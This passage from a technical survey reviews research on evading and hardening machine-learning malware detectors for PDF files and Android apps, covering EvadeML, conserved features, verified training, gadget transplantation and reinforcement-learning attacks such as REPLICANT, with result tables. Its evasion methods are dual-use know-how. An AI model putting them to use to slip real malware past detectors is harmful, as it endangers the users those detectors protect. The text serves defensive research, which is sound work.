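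That attacker has to know which features the detector uses. EvadeML, introduced in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), needs only the detector's scores. It runs a genetic search, which makes random variants of a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising and varies those again. Each change deletes an object, inserts one from a benign PDF or swaps two. EvadeML gets the detector's score for every variant and opens the variant in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the file does. A variant that no longer shows the malicious behaviour is useless, even if the detector scores it as benign. With the usual settings, the search keeps 48 variants at a time and runs for up to 20 generations.

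Xu, Qi and Evans reported that their attack, EvadeML, found evasive variants of all 500 malicious files they tried, against both PDFRate and SL2013. Tong and colleagues later found a bug that made EvadeML calculate the wrong feature vectors. With the bug fixed, the attack on SL2013 failed for 16% of their test files.

*Poster: Automatically Evading Classifiers*, a conference poster by the EvadeML researchers, points out that the evasive files behave like the originals but have widely different features. Simulations that penalize the attacker for every changed feature may never search far enough from the original to find such files.

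### Retraining on files and on feature vectors

Tong and colleagues hardened each detector in two ways. Both use RAD's loop of attacking the classifier and retraining it. In one version the attacker is EvadeML, which changes real files. In the other it edits the feature vector $x_M$ of a malicious file to minimise

$$Q(x)=f(x)+\lambda\sum_i (x_i-x_{M,i})^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the detector's score. With yes-or-no features, the sum is just the number of changes. At the setting that Tong and colleagues mostly used, $\lambda=0.005$, a hundred changes cost the attacker only 0.5. The attacker may add or remove any feature.

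The files came from Contagio, a public malware archive, with about 10,000 PDFs for training and another 10,000 for testing. Xu, Qi and Evans had selected 500 of the malicious files because they reliably showed malicious behaviour in the sandbox. Tong and colleagues used 40 of these 500 as seeds, or starting files, for retraining on EvadeML, and kept 100 others for testing. Robustness here means the share of the 100 test seeds that EvadeML fails to disguise when it attacks the finished detector.

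| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on feature vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% |
| PDFRate, real-valued features | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% |

Retraining on EvadeML worked well for every detector that needed it. For SL2013, retraining took ten rounds, and the attack began to fail noticeably only after the sixth. A single round, like the one Lowd and Meek tried on spam filters, would have left most of the vulnerability in place.

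After retraining on feature vectors, about a third of the test seeds could still evade the two structural detectors. With only 100 seeds, a result of 62% could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the difference between 62% and 96% is too large to be chance. The smaller differences in the table, such as 96% against 100%, are too small to support a conclusion.

PDFRate with yes-or-no features records only whether each value is zero. EvadeML could not evade this version even without retraining, which surprised Tong and colleagues. EvadeML may have failed because extra copies of something already in the file no longer change the feature vector, which removes many of the small steps by which a search lowers the score.

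### Features that the malware needs

The simulated attacker could remove the malware's script and still count as malicious, which no real attacker can do. Deleting the path /OpenAction/JS takes one change. The resulting vector enters the training data as malware, although a file with those features might do nothing. Training on such examples can make the detector rely less on a useful sign of malware and flag harmless files.

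Tong and colleagues' remedy was to find the conserved features and forbid the simulated attacker to change them. They found them by experiment:

1. Delete each object of a malicious file in turn, and open the result in the sandbox. If the malware still works, the object's path is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a benign PDF. If the malware still works, rule out that path too.
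3. Combine the results for all the malicious files. Drop a path, along with any paths that depend on it, if at least three times as many files can do without it as need it.

The last rule keeps a path on the list if 10 files need it and 25 don't, but removes it if 10 need it and 30 don't. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate with yes-or-no features. SL2013's eight are /Pages, /Names, three JavaScript paths below /Names, and /OpenAction with two of its entries.

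Ordinary statistical methods don't find the conserved features. Tong and colleagues trained a linear version of SL2013 with a penalty that removes all but the most useful features. When eight remained, only three were conserved, and EvadeML evaded this classifier easily. To include all eight conserved features, the method had to keep 510. These methods measure how well a feature separates the files as they are, not whether an attacker can change it. A missing author name is good evidence of malware because malware writers rarely fill it in, but they easily could. The path /Pages is also common in benign files, but removing it can break the malicious script. In the study of malicious websites, too, the attacks didn't rely on the features that best separated unaltered sites.

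EvadeML never evaded a version of SL2013 that used only the conserved features. However, this version missed 11% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 4%, so it would be of little practical use. Checking only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-positive rate.

Conserved features are better used to constrain the simulated attack. The attack still minimises $Q(x)$, but $x_i$ must now equal $x_{M,i}$ for every conserved feature. The detector still uses all its features. Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the JavaScript features, since an expert would probably choose these.

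| Robustness to EvadeML after retraining on feature vectors | Nothing held fixed | All conserved features fixed | Only JavaScript features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 62% | 87% | 100% |
| Hidost | 70% | 100% | 53% |

Holding all the conserved features fixed helped both detectors. Holding only the JavaScript features fixed helped SL2013 even more, but it left Hidost worse off than holding no features fixed. Since the two detectors represent files in nearly the same way, it is hard to see how a defender could have predicted this difference.

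### Attacks that the defender did not train against

Detectors hardened on EvadeML did badly when Tong and colleagues tested them with several weaker attacks, even though EvadeML can delete and swap objects as well as insert them.

The hardened detectors differed most clearly against MalGAN, an attack that trains two neural networks. One adds features to malware, and the other learns to imitate the target detector so that the first can train against the imitation. The attacker knows which features the target uses but receives only labels from it. Detectors hardened on EvadeML fell to 0% robustness in most cases, while those hardened on feature vectors with the conserved features held fixed stayed at 100% in every case.

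MalGAN did not build any PDFs in this test. Tong and colleagues still count it as a realizable attack because it only adds features, and an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a PDF. But it resembles the feature-space attack used in training more than it resembles EvadeML, and this similarity may have favoured the detectors trained on feature vectors.

The amount of training may also have mattered. To save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 seeds, whereas their general procedure alters every malicious training file. If they followed that procedure for the feature-space attack, they trained those detectors on evasions of more than 5,000 files. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attacks on real files are inherently worse for training, although they are much slower to produce.

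The other tests did use real files:

- **Stronger imitation.** Tong and colleagues improved the 2014 imitation attack by copying the 30 benign files that the detector found most benign, and by discarding results that no longer worked. This got most malware past the real-valued PDFRate hardened on EvadeML, but the versions hardened on feature vectors remained robust.
- **Reverse mimicry.** This attack starts from a benign PDF and inserts a malicious script. It defeated most of the detectors hardened on EvadeML. It also got many files past the classifiers that used only conserved features, because it put the script at paths too rare for SL2013 or Hidost to record. For Hidost, retraining with the conserved features held fixed gave nearly 20 percentage points more robustness than using those features alone.
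- **A purpose-built attack.** Mimicus failed to recognise keywords written in an alternative encoding that the PDF standard permits. By exploiting this bug, Tong and colleagues reduced the PDFRate classifier that used only conserved features to 0%. The real-valued version hardened on EvadeML fell to 30%, while the yes-or-no version retrained with conserved features held fixed kept 98%.

The detector did not depend on the conserved features, because retraining had also led it to use many others. This explains the last result, in which the attack hid the conserved features, which the simulated attacker had to leave unchanged.

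### False alarms and limits

Retraining on EvadeML barely affected performance on unaltered files. Retraining on feature vectors reduced it more, though the usual summary statistic, the AUC, makes this hard to notice. The AUC is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, and it stayed near or above 99% for all the retrained detectors. But it averages over every possible threshold, while a malware detector has to work at very low false-positive rates. At false-positive rates below about 1%, Hidost retrained on feature vectors caught markedly less malware than the original, and real-valued PDFRate had the same problem below 1.5%. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered much of the loss for SL2013 and for PDFRate with yes-or-no features.

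The method for finding conserved features works only with binary features, and its results depend on the malware that Tong and colleagues used. Most of the conserved features of SL2013 concern scripts or actions that start when the document opens, but 14% of the malicious Contagio files contained no JavaScript. A new type of exploit might need quite different features. None of the attacks in the study used white-box access to search for weaknesses in a hardened detector, so the 100% figures are not worst-case results.

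The files date from 2013 or earlier. *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection* (2026) uses a newer collection of 24,337 PDFs, whose malicious files come from 2017 to 2025, but the paper is about detection rather than these defences. In a real mail system, the attacker may also be able to avoid the PDF detector by fooling the component that identifies file types, as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail's.

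### Proving that some changes cannot work

All of these robustness figures depend on how well the attack searches. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted guarantees that would hold however clever the attacker was. They were also worried about false alarms. When EvadeML's designers retrained a detector on evasive files, its false-positive rate rose to up to 85%. Tong and colleagues saw no comparable rise, perhaps because they added variants of only 40 files to the training data.

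Chen and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training on malware that the attacker has altered without limit, because its features end up close to those of benign files. They limit how many branches directly below the PDF's root can differ between the original and the altered file. Their feature set has 42 possible branches. Inserting benign pages changes only the /Pages branch, so it counts as one change however many pages the attacker adds. That branch has 1,195 yes-or-no features, so it has $2^{1195}$ possible versions.

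No program can try them all, but it can calculate a range for the score. Take an invented detector with the score

$$1.0+2.0\,x_{\text{script}}-0.4\,x_{\text{length}}-0.3\,x_{\text{type}},$$

where the last two features belong to the metadata branch. A malicious file with a script and no metadata scores 3.0. Inserting metadata can raise either or both of these features from 0 to 1, so the score must stay between 2.3 and 3.0. Since 2.3 is still above zero, no insertion in this branch can evade the detector.

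For a neural network, the program has to carry such ranges through every layer, and they tend to become too wide. For example, if two neurons both equal the same feature, their difference is always 0, but simple range arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which tracks some of these connections and so gives tighter ranges. During training, they minimise the sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss in the range.

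The next table gives the share of malicious test files for which the analysis proves that no change of the stated kind evades detection. The adversarially trained network learned from simulated insertions and deletions of whole branches, and its training did not use the range calculation.

| Training | False-positive rate | Delete within one branch | Insert within one branch | Delete within two branches | Insert anywhere |
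|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Verified against changes in one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Also verified against insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

The guarantees would raise the number of false alarms among 10,000 benign PDFs from 7 to 56 or 189. A figure of 0% means only that the analysis could prove nothing. The adversarially trained network still caught 84.6% of the malware when Chen and colleagues attacked it with a gradient search limited to insertions in one branch, and 94.7% when the search could insert anywhere. Every evasion allowed under the tighter limit was also allowed under the looser one, so the second search must have missed some evasions that the first had found.

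#### Attackers who ignore the limit

A real attacker can change any number of branches. Chen and colleagues ran an improved EvadeML against the network verified for changes in one branch, and it eventually disguised every seed. The training did make this harder. Disguising all the seeds took up to 475 feature changes per file, compared with 133 for the ordinary network, and up to 21 times as many edits to the PDF.

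The network that was also verified against insertion anywhere resisted this attack, partly because EvadeML sometimes deleted the exploit while trying to lower the score. Chen and colleagues then wrote an attack specifically for this defence. It moves the exploit to a different trigger in the document and spreads its other changes over many branches. After three weeks, it had evaded the detector with 56% of the seeds. The verified guarantee still held, because it does not cover these changes.

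Reverse mimicry falls outside it too, because the attacker starts from a benign file. The network that was verified against changes in one branch caught none of 250 working attack files, and the more heavily protected network caught 50.8%.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a feature-space attack can exaggerate the danger. After an unlimited gradient search, the tested networks detected an average of only 0.62% of the altered feature vectors. They then built PDFs to match those vectors and counted an attack as failed if the file no longer worked. By this measure, robustness was 94.25%.

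### Later tests of the hardened detectors

A group from Wuhan University and Tulane University has since retested these detectors in two papers. In *VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025), an adaptive version of EvadeML evaded Chen and colleagues' robust model more than half the time, which agrees with the original result. It evaded the group's own detector, also called VAPD, 6.01% of the time. VAPD learns only from benign PDFs, so the defender doesn't have to simulate any attacks. It compresses each file's features and then reconstructs them, and a large reconstruction error indicates a file unlike those it learned from. Liu, Ming and colleagues put its training overhead at 4.8% of the earlier robust model's.

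Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, downloaded two hardened models that earlier researchers had released, Tong and colleagues' version of Hidost with conserved features and Chen and colleagues' network with the most guarantees. They tested both on Contagio and on about 45,000 newer files.

| | Tong and colleagues' model | Chen and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate, Contagio | 4.96% | 1.89% |
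| False-positive rate, newer files | 12.59% | 25.28% |
| Missed malware, newer files | 2.69% | 2.96% |
| Still detected under a gradient attack | 94% | 0% |
| Still detected under a genetic attack | 71% | 81% |

Tong and colleagues' model had an AUC of 99.8% on Contagio, but at its released threshold it raised false alarms on almost 5% of benign files. On newer files, both models caught about 97% of malware but also blocked between an eighth and a quarter of benign files. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute these false alarms to drift, since benign PDFs have changed more than malicious ones, and they also think hardening made the models too likely to flag files as malicious. They did not test the original, unhardened versions, so their results cannot separate the two causes.

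The two attacks in the table edited feature vectors. The gradient attack is white-box and the genetic one uses only the model's scores, yet Tong and colleagues' model did better against the gradient attack. This suggests the gradient search got stuck, as it had on Biggio and colleagues' neural networks. The 71% against the genetic attack is therefore more informative, and a better search might lower it. Against real files made by reverse mimicry, both models caught somewhat more than half.

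Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a detector that treats a PDF as a graph of linked objects and uses a language model to describe each object. Their best version caught all the reverse-mimicry files, with a false-positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio and 4.77% on the newer files. But its language model had been trained on unlabelled copies of the newer test files, and a version without that training caught only 42% of the reverse-mimicry files. They did not run EvadeML against either version, so the only attack on real files they tested was reverse mimicry, which needs no information about the detector.

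The most recent proposal, Anvitha's master's thesis *Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), has a similar gap. It describes a detector that measures statistical properties of a file's bytes before and after decompression. Nine kinds of structural change produced no evasions, but the thesis simulated their effect on the features and did not change real files.

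## Android malware: hardening against learned attacks, and new attacker capabilities

Editing an Android app poses much the same difficulty as editing a PDF. Removing a part may break the malware, but adding one usually doesn't. Researchers have trained attack programs that learn from experience which additions evade detection, and have used these programs to harden detectors. They have also tested the hardened detectors against additions that were not used in training.

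### Drebin and evenly spread weights

An Android app is a compressed archive. Its manifest file lists the app's components, such as screens and background services, and the permissions and hardware it requests. Another file holds the compiled code. Drebin, a 2014 detector that became the standard in this field, examines both files without running the app. Its eight sets of features include requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses in the code. Each feature is 1 if the app contains the item and 0 if not. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then adds up the weights of the features present, as the spam filters did.

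In an invented example, an app can send text messages (+1.2), reads the phone's ID number (+0.9) and contacts a suspicious server (+0.7). With these weights and a constant of −1.0, the app scores 1.8 and Drebin flags it. Adding a screen from a popular advertising library (−1.3) and a common settings screen (−0.6) lowers the score to −0.1, and the app passes.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried to make this harder by spreading the weights more evenly. Their detector, SecSVM, solves the ordinary SVM training problem with a limit $k$ on the size of every weight:

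$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\, w\cdot w + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to } -k\le w_j\le k.$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the score of training app $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 for malware and −1 for benign apps. The sum penalises apps that score on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it, and $C$ sets how much this penalty matters compared with keeping the weights small. If $k$ is 0.25, no added feature can lower the score by more than 0.25, so an app that scores 1.8 needs at least eight new features to be classified as benign. Lowd and Meek had penalised large weights in spam filters for the same reason, but without a fixed limit.

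As intended, the limit forced an attacker to change more features to evade SecSVM than to evade Drebin. This makes evasion harder only if changing each feature takes the attacker some effort.

### Moving working code into malware

In a real app, features rarely change one at a time. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for an attack on real software:

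1. The attacker has an automatic way to make the changes. (These changes are the capability set.)
2. The altered app still does what the original did.
3. It looks like a genuine app to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes survive ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

Some earlier attacks failed the last condition. One attack added unused permissions to the app's manifest, so a defender could find and remove them without machine learning.

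Pierazzi and colleagues met the conditions by transplanting code from benign apps. To give malware the feature "contains this settings screen", their program finds a benign app with that screen and copies the screen, everything it depends on, and the statements needed to open it. The program inserts this self-contained piece of code, called a gadget, behind a condition that is always false but that analysis tools cannot easily recognise as false. The new code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. Drebin still records the new features because it analyses apps without running them.

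A gadget also brings features that the attacker did not ask for. The settings screen may call system functions or contain web addresses of its own. If $x$ is the original feature vector and $\delta$ the change the attacker wanted, the altered app has the features

$$x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for these side effects. They can raise the score as well as lower it, and the same gadget can have different side effects in different apps. A successful feature-space attack therefore does not guarantee a successful attack on the app. The reverse does hold: if no permitted change to the feature vector evades the detector, no real app can either.

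To prepare the attack, the researchers took the 500 features that Drebin weighted most strongly toward benign and looked for up to five gadgets for each. They measured each gadget's side effects by inserting it into a nearly empty app, and discarded any that made the app look more malicious overall. The attack then ranks the remaining gadgets by how much they would lower a given malware sample's score, counting only features the sample lacks, and adds them in that order until the classifier labels the app benign. A gadget may add at most one new permission, and never one that Android classes as dangerous.

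They tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Every malicious app that Drebin or SecSVM had caught evaded that detector after the attack, excluding apps on which the transplant software crashed. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. They checked that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but could not test every function.

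SecSVM forced the attacker to add more features, more than 50 on average, but the resulting apps were hardly different in size and complexity from those that evaded Drebin. One gadget can supply many features, so the feature count overstated the extra effort. Even before any attack, SecSVM missed 31% of the 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 10% for Drebin, although the two may have had different false-positive rates.

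Most later attacks on Android detectors also only add benign code. This leaves the malware's own features in place, including any conserved ones, so the attacker does not need to know which parts the malware depends on. Moving malicious code into a benign app instead would be just as easy to program, but Pierazzi and colleagues had no collection of apps with the malicious lines marked. Monotone classifiers, whose scores cannot fall when an app gains a feature, are a direct response to attacks that add code.

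### When hardening works and when it fails

Many researchers have tried adversarial training on malware detectors, usually with one type of classifier and often without testing the result against realistic attacks. To investigate what makes adversarial training work or fail on Android, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models over more than six months (*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, 2024).

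They compared linear SVMs, decision trees and neural networks on two feature sets. Drebin's is very large and mostly zeros, while RAMDA has only a few hundred features, chosen from the same permissions, function calls and similar items. They tested the detectors with two realizable attacks that add benign code. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues (the "greedy attack" from here on) uses full knowledge of the detector and always adds the gadget that helps most. EvadeDroid tries additions and requires no knowledge of how the detector works.

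The next table shows how much hardening raised the neural networks' detection rate on attacked malware. The third training attack, JSMA, edits feature vectors without regard to whether an app could have the resulting features.

| Attack used in training | Drebin features: gain against greedy attack | Drebin features: gain against EvadeDroid | RAMDA features: gain against greedy attack | RAMDA features: gain against EvadeDroid |
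|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 63.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0% | 17.7% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% | 51.2% | 65.4% |

On Drebin's features, hardening on either realizable attack gave no useful protection against the other, even though both add code from benign apps. Similarly, trees trained against one algorithm for disguising malicious websites missed most of the sites disguised by another. Hardening on the unrealistic attack protected against both realizable ones. On RAMDA's features, however, hardening on EvadeDroid worked best.

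Bostani and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the features changed during training and those changed in the later attack. They counted how often each feature changed in both, and found that training for the best-protected networks had often changed the features that the attacker later used. A small feature set gives the attacker fewer features to change, so training covers a larger share of them. This fits the PDF results, where detectors trained on edited feature vectors withstood several attacks that defeated detectors hardened on real files.

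Training on unrealistic attacks can lower a detector's accuracy on unaltered apps. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses more malware or raises more false alarms. On RAMDA's features, the linear SVM's F1 fell from 71.3% to 54.6% after training on JSMA, but only to 70.9% after training on the greedy attack. The neural networks lost little with either. Linear models are less able to adapt, because lowering a feature's weight to resist one attack changes the score of every app with that feature. For the same reason, adding more attacked malware to the training data often made the neural networks more robust, but made the linear models markedly less accurate on unaltered apps.

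Training on realizable attacks is also slow. Altering a real app took more than 200 seconds, while altering a feature vector took less than a tenth of a second. Calculating the effect of each gadget in advance cut the time per app to about one second, but a single pass through the training data could still take 15 hours.

Some of these results are unstable. One decision tree caught 58.1% of the malware altered by the greedy attack when both training and attack allowed 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. The limit of 55 does not itself explain the drop. Bostani and colleagues argue that repeating every experiment is impractical in a study of this size, so small differences between individual models mean little, but the contrast between 63.6% and 0.3% is much harder to attribute to chance.

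### An attacker that learns from practice

The greedy attack starts from scratch with each app, whereas a program trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards for successful actions, can reuse what worked before. *Robust Android Malware Detection System against Adversarial Attacks using Q-Learning* (2021) describes an early attack of this kind that changed at most five features per app. With full knowledge of the detector, it succeeded 44.28% of the time on average, and a defence cut this to about a third.

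*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker that also learns when to send a query. It first trains on a surrogate model. At each step it uses the malicious app's current feature vector to choose whether to add a gadget or submit the app. If it adds a gadget, a second part of the program chooses which one. The attacker receives 100 points if the app passes, and loses one point for every gadget it adds and every query that the detector flags.

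Suppose an app needs five gadgets. An attacker that submits after adding each gadget has four failures and scores 100 − 5 − 4 = 91. One that adds all five before submitting scores 95, and one that adds fifteen to be safe scores only 85. Over thousands of practice attempts, the program learns which gadgets suit which apps and roughly how many to add before submitting. During practice, the researchers also force it to submit at every tenth step, without penalty, because it would otherwise learn early on to avoid submitting altogether.

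Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from the app's current features. The attacker then uses the policy against the real target, which returns only "malicious" or "benign". If the target still flags the app, the attacker uses the policy to add more gadgets and tries again, up to a limit of twenty queries.

#### Results against detectors it had not seen

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious, to test seven detectors, including Drebin's linear SVM, SecSVM, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and several neural networks. They trained each detector on three feature sets, containing 10,000, 11,912 and 379 features. They always trained the attacker's surrogate and the target on separate data, and the attacked malware came from the year after the target's training data.

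In the matched setting, the surrogate had the same design and features as the target. The researchers also tried all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, most of which differed in at least one of design, features and training year.

| Attack | Success, matched setting (average queries) | Success, all combinations (average queries) |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% (3.6) | 78.8% (7.4) |
| Greedy attack | 77.7% (6.5) | 65.2% (9.3) |
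| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% (10.6) | 61.5% (10.6) |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% (9.9) | 56.6% (11.7) |
| Random choices | 62.6% (10.0) | 59.4% (10.4) |

In the last row, an attacker that chose its gadgets and when to query at random still evaded detection 59.4% of the time, so much of the danger comes from having a large supply of working gadgets. Learning raised the evasion rate by about 19 percentage points and saved three queries per app.

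The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid. Both were designed to use the target's score, but here they had to rely on the surrogate's. This makes the comparison more realistic for an attacker who sees only labels, but it does not show how the attacks compare when the target's scores are available.

The policy the attacker learned on a surrogate was more useful against the target than a stock of finished evasions. Of the apps that had evaded the surrogate, 43.3% also evaded the target when sent unchanged. The policy exceeded this rate within about three queries because it could keep changing an app that failed. It succeeded 87.4% of the time when the target differed from the surrogate only in its type of classifier, but 78.8% when only the feature set differed. In the second case, some of the gadgets the policy had learned to use had no effect on the features the target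 recorded.

#### What the success rate leaves out

These percentages count only malware that all seven detectors had caught before the attack, which makes the comparison between detectors fair but leaves out most of the malware. Even without an attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of malicious apps from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. If REPLICANT succeeded 78.8% of the time on all the 2022 malware the detectors caught, the total share missed would rise to about 92%. The true figure could be higher, since malware that all seven detectors catch is probably the most obvious kind.

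Drift also made the remaining malware easier to disguise. REPLICANT's success rate was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year, 78.7% on malware from one year later and 95.4% on malware from three years later.

McFadden and colleagues took gadgets from real apps, worked out each gadget's effect on the features in advance, and ran the attacks on feature vectors. They blocked combinations of gadgets whose code would conflict. This method is much closer to a realizable attack than freely editing the vector, and it made nearly 380,000 evaluations feasible. But a gadget's side effects can vary between apps, so building and running all the altered apps might have produced a somewhat different success rate.

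### Fifteen rounds of hardening

To harden a detector, McFadden and colleagues give the attacker full access to it. This white-box version of REPLICANT sees the detector's score and earns points for every reduction. It no longer needs to ration its queries. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a new attacker from scratch against the current detector.
2. Collect every different evasion that it produces during its training, including the clumsy early ones.
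3. Add these to the detector's training data as malware, and retrain the detector.

The loop resembles RAD, which retrains until the simulated attacker finds nothing new, but here the researchers stop after fifteen rounds. They also double the attacker's training time every five rounds. With constant training time, the number of new evasions fell from 15,776 in the first round to 134 in the tenth and 88 in the eleventh. With the increased training time, it was 541 in the tenth round and rose to 3,444 in the eleventh, when the time doubled again. The attacker with constant training time found few new evasions because it was undertrained, not because the detector had few weaknesses left, so using a lack of new evasions as a stopping rule can be misleading. With the longer training, the last round still produced 221 new evasions, so RAD's guarantee would not apply.

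The researchers hardened a second set of detectors the same way, using the greedy attack. They then attacked both sets with white-box versions of both attackers, using Drebin's features. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Detector | REPLICANT, after hardening on REPLICANT | REPLICANT, after hardening on greedy attack | Greedy attack, after hardening on REPLICANT | Greedy attack, after hardening on greedy attack |
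|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 7.6% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 12.2% |
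| **Mean** | **9.9%** | **62.4%** | **16.3%** | **35.6%** |

Hardening on REPLICANT reduced mean success to 9.9% for REPLICANT itself and 16.3% for the greedy attack, which was not used in that training. After hardening on the greedy attack, mean success was 62.4% for REPLICANT and 35.6% for the greedy attack. Results varied widely between detectors. The linear SVM gained nothing from fifteen rounds of hardening on the greedy attack. HCC remained vulnerable to the greedy attack on just over half of its malware after hardening on REPLICANT, and on nearly half after hardening on the greedy attack itself.

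#### Why varied attacks train better

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the attacks. The greedy attack always picks the most effective gadget, so it reuses the same few within a round. The detector learns to detect those, but many other ways to evade it remain. An attacker that is still learning chooses partly at random and finds many ways to evade the detector, so the detector is trained on many disguised versions of each app. Bostani and colleagues' finding about overlap is consistent with this explanation, because varied attacks are more likely to change the features that a later attacker will use.

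The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out others. REPLICANT may also have supplied more training examples than the greedy attack, and quantity alone might help. Hardening on the random attacker would have been an informative comparison, because that attacker also produces varied evasions and evaded unhardened detectors more than half the time without any learning. If it hardened detectors nearly as well, defenders could avoid training an attacker in every round.

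#### The price in ordinary accuracy

On unaltered apps, the mean F1 score in the first month after training fell from 80.4% to 74.8%. Hardening on the greedy attack lowered it less, to 77.3%. The drop again depended on the type of detector. SecSVM's score fell from 78.7% to 60.8% and the linear SVM's from 81.7% to 73.7%, while the random forest's fell only 1.5 points and DeepDrebin's did not fall. The random forest therefore had the best combination of robustness and accuracy in the study, although a defender might overlook it because of the field's general preference for neural networks.

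The F1 scores do not show how much of these losses came from false alarms rather than missed malware. Over the following three years, the hardened detectors overtook the originals: their mean F1 score averaged 29.5%, against 26.7% for the originals. Training on altered malware apparently helped a little with later malware too, but both scores are too low to satisfy a defender.

### When the attacker finds new gadgets

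In the tests above, the defender trained with every gadget that the attacker would later use. A real attacker can harvest more gadgets from any new benign app. McFadden and colleagues therefore divided the gadgets in half and hardened the detectors on one half. They first gave the attacker that same half, then steadily added gadgets from the other.

Against detectors hardened on REPLICANT, the attack's success rate rose from 8.7% with only the shared gadgets to 91.3% with the full set. Against detectors hardened on the greedy attack, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The detectors hardened on REPLICANT still did better at every stage, but their advantage shrank from 41 percentage points to about five.

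The reason is easy to see in a linear detector. Suppose the training gadgets add an advertising screen and a settings screen, which originally had weights of −1.3 and −0.6. Hardening moves both weights close to zero, so adding those screens no longer gets the invented app from the beginning of this section past the detector. But the training never added the login screen to malware, because that screen comes from the other half of the gadgets. If the login screen still has a weight of −1.9, adding it alone lowers the app's score from 1.8 to −0.1.

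The new gadgets came from the same collection as the old ones, and the attacker inserted them in the same way, so a defender might have expected some of the protection to carry over. The result does not show how quickly a real attacker could double the supply of gadgets, and hardening on a much larger collection might leave fewer useful ones undiscovered. Even so, the attack's success rate after hardening depends as much on the particular list of gadgets as on the detector. McFadden and colleagues accept this limit and leave the search for the strongest capability set to other work, such as *DroidBreaker* (2026).

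### Updating a hardened detector

Defenders already have to retrain Android detectors often because of drift. To save labour, they can use active learning, in which analysts label only the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence. McFadden and colleagues simulated monthly updates with 400 such apps from 2022 to 2024 and combined them with hardening in several ways. The last method in the table, robust active learning, runs one round of hardening each month on the newly collected malware and includes the resulting evasions in the update.

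| Method | Average F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates, no hardening | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing against evasion. They also weakened existing protection, and a hardened detector that had let through 0.1% of the white-box attacks let through 19.4% after these updates. Each update trained the detector on current apps but included no new simulated attacks, so the detector lost some of what it had learned about disguised malware. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam filter had forgotten old attacks in a similar way. Adding fresh attacks to each update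 prevented nearly all of this loss, but F1 was 0.8 points lower than with ordinary updates. An F1 of 49.0% is still low, so a detector with that score might miss half of all malware while half of its alarms were false.

The attackers in this test kept the policy they had learned at the start and never adapted to the hardened or updated detectors. Another result from the same study suggests that adapting makes a large difference. Against detectors hardened once, the fixed white-box attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time, while a new one trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The figures cover different periods, so this roughly hundredfold difference is not a strict comparison. The 0.6% for robust active learning therefore measures protection only against attackers that do not adapt to the defense. A harder test would train a new attacker after every monthly update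 and let it harvest gadgets from that month's benign apps.

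## Windows malware: adversarial training on executable files

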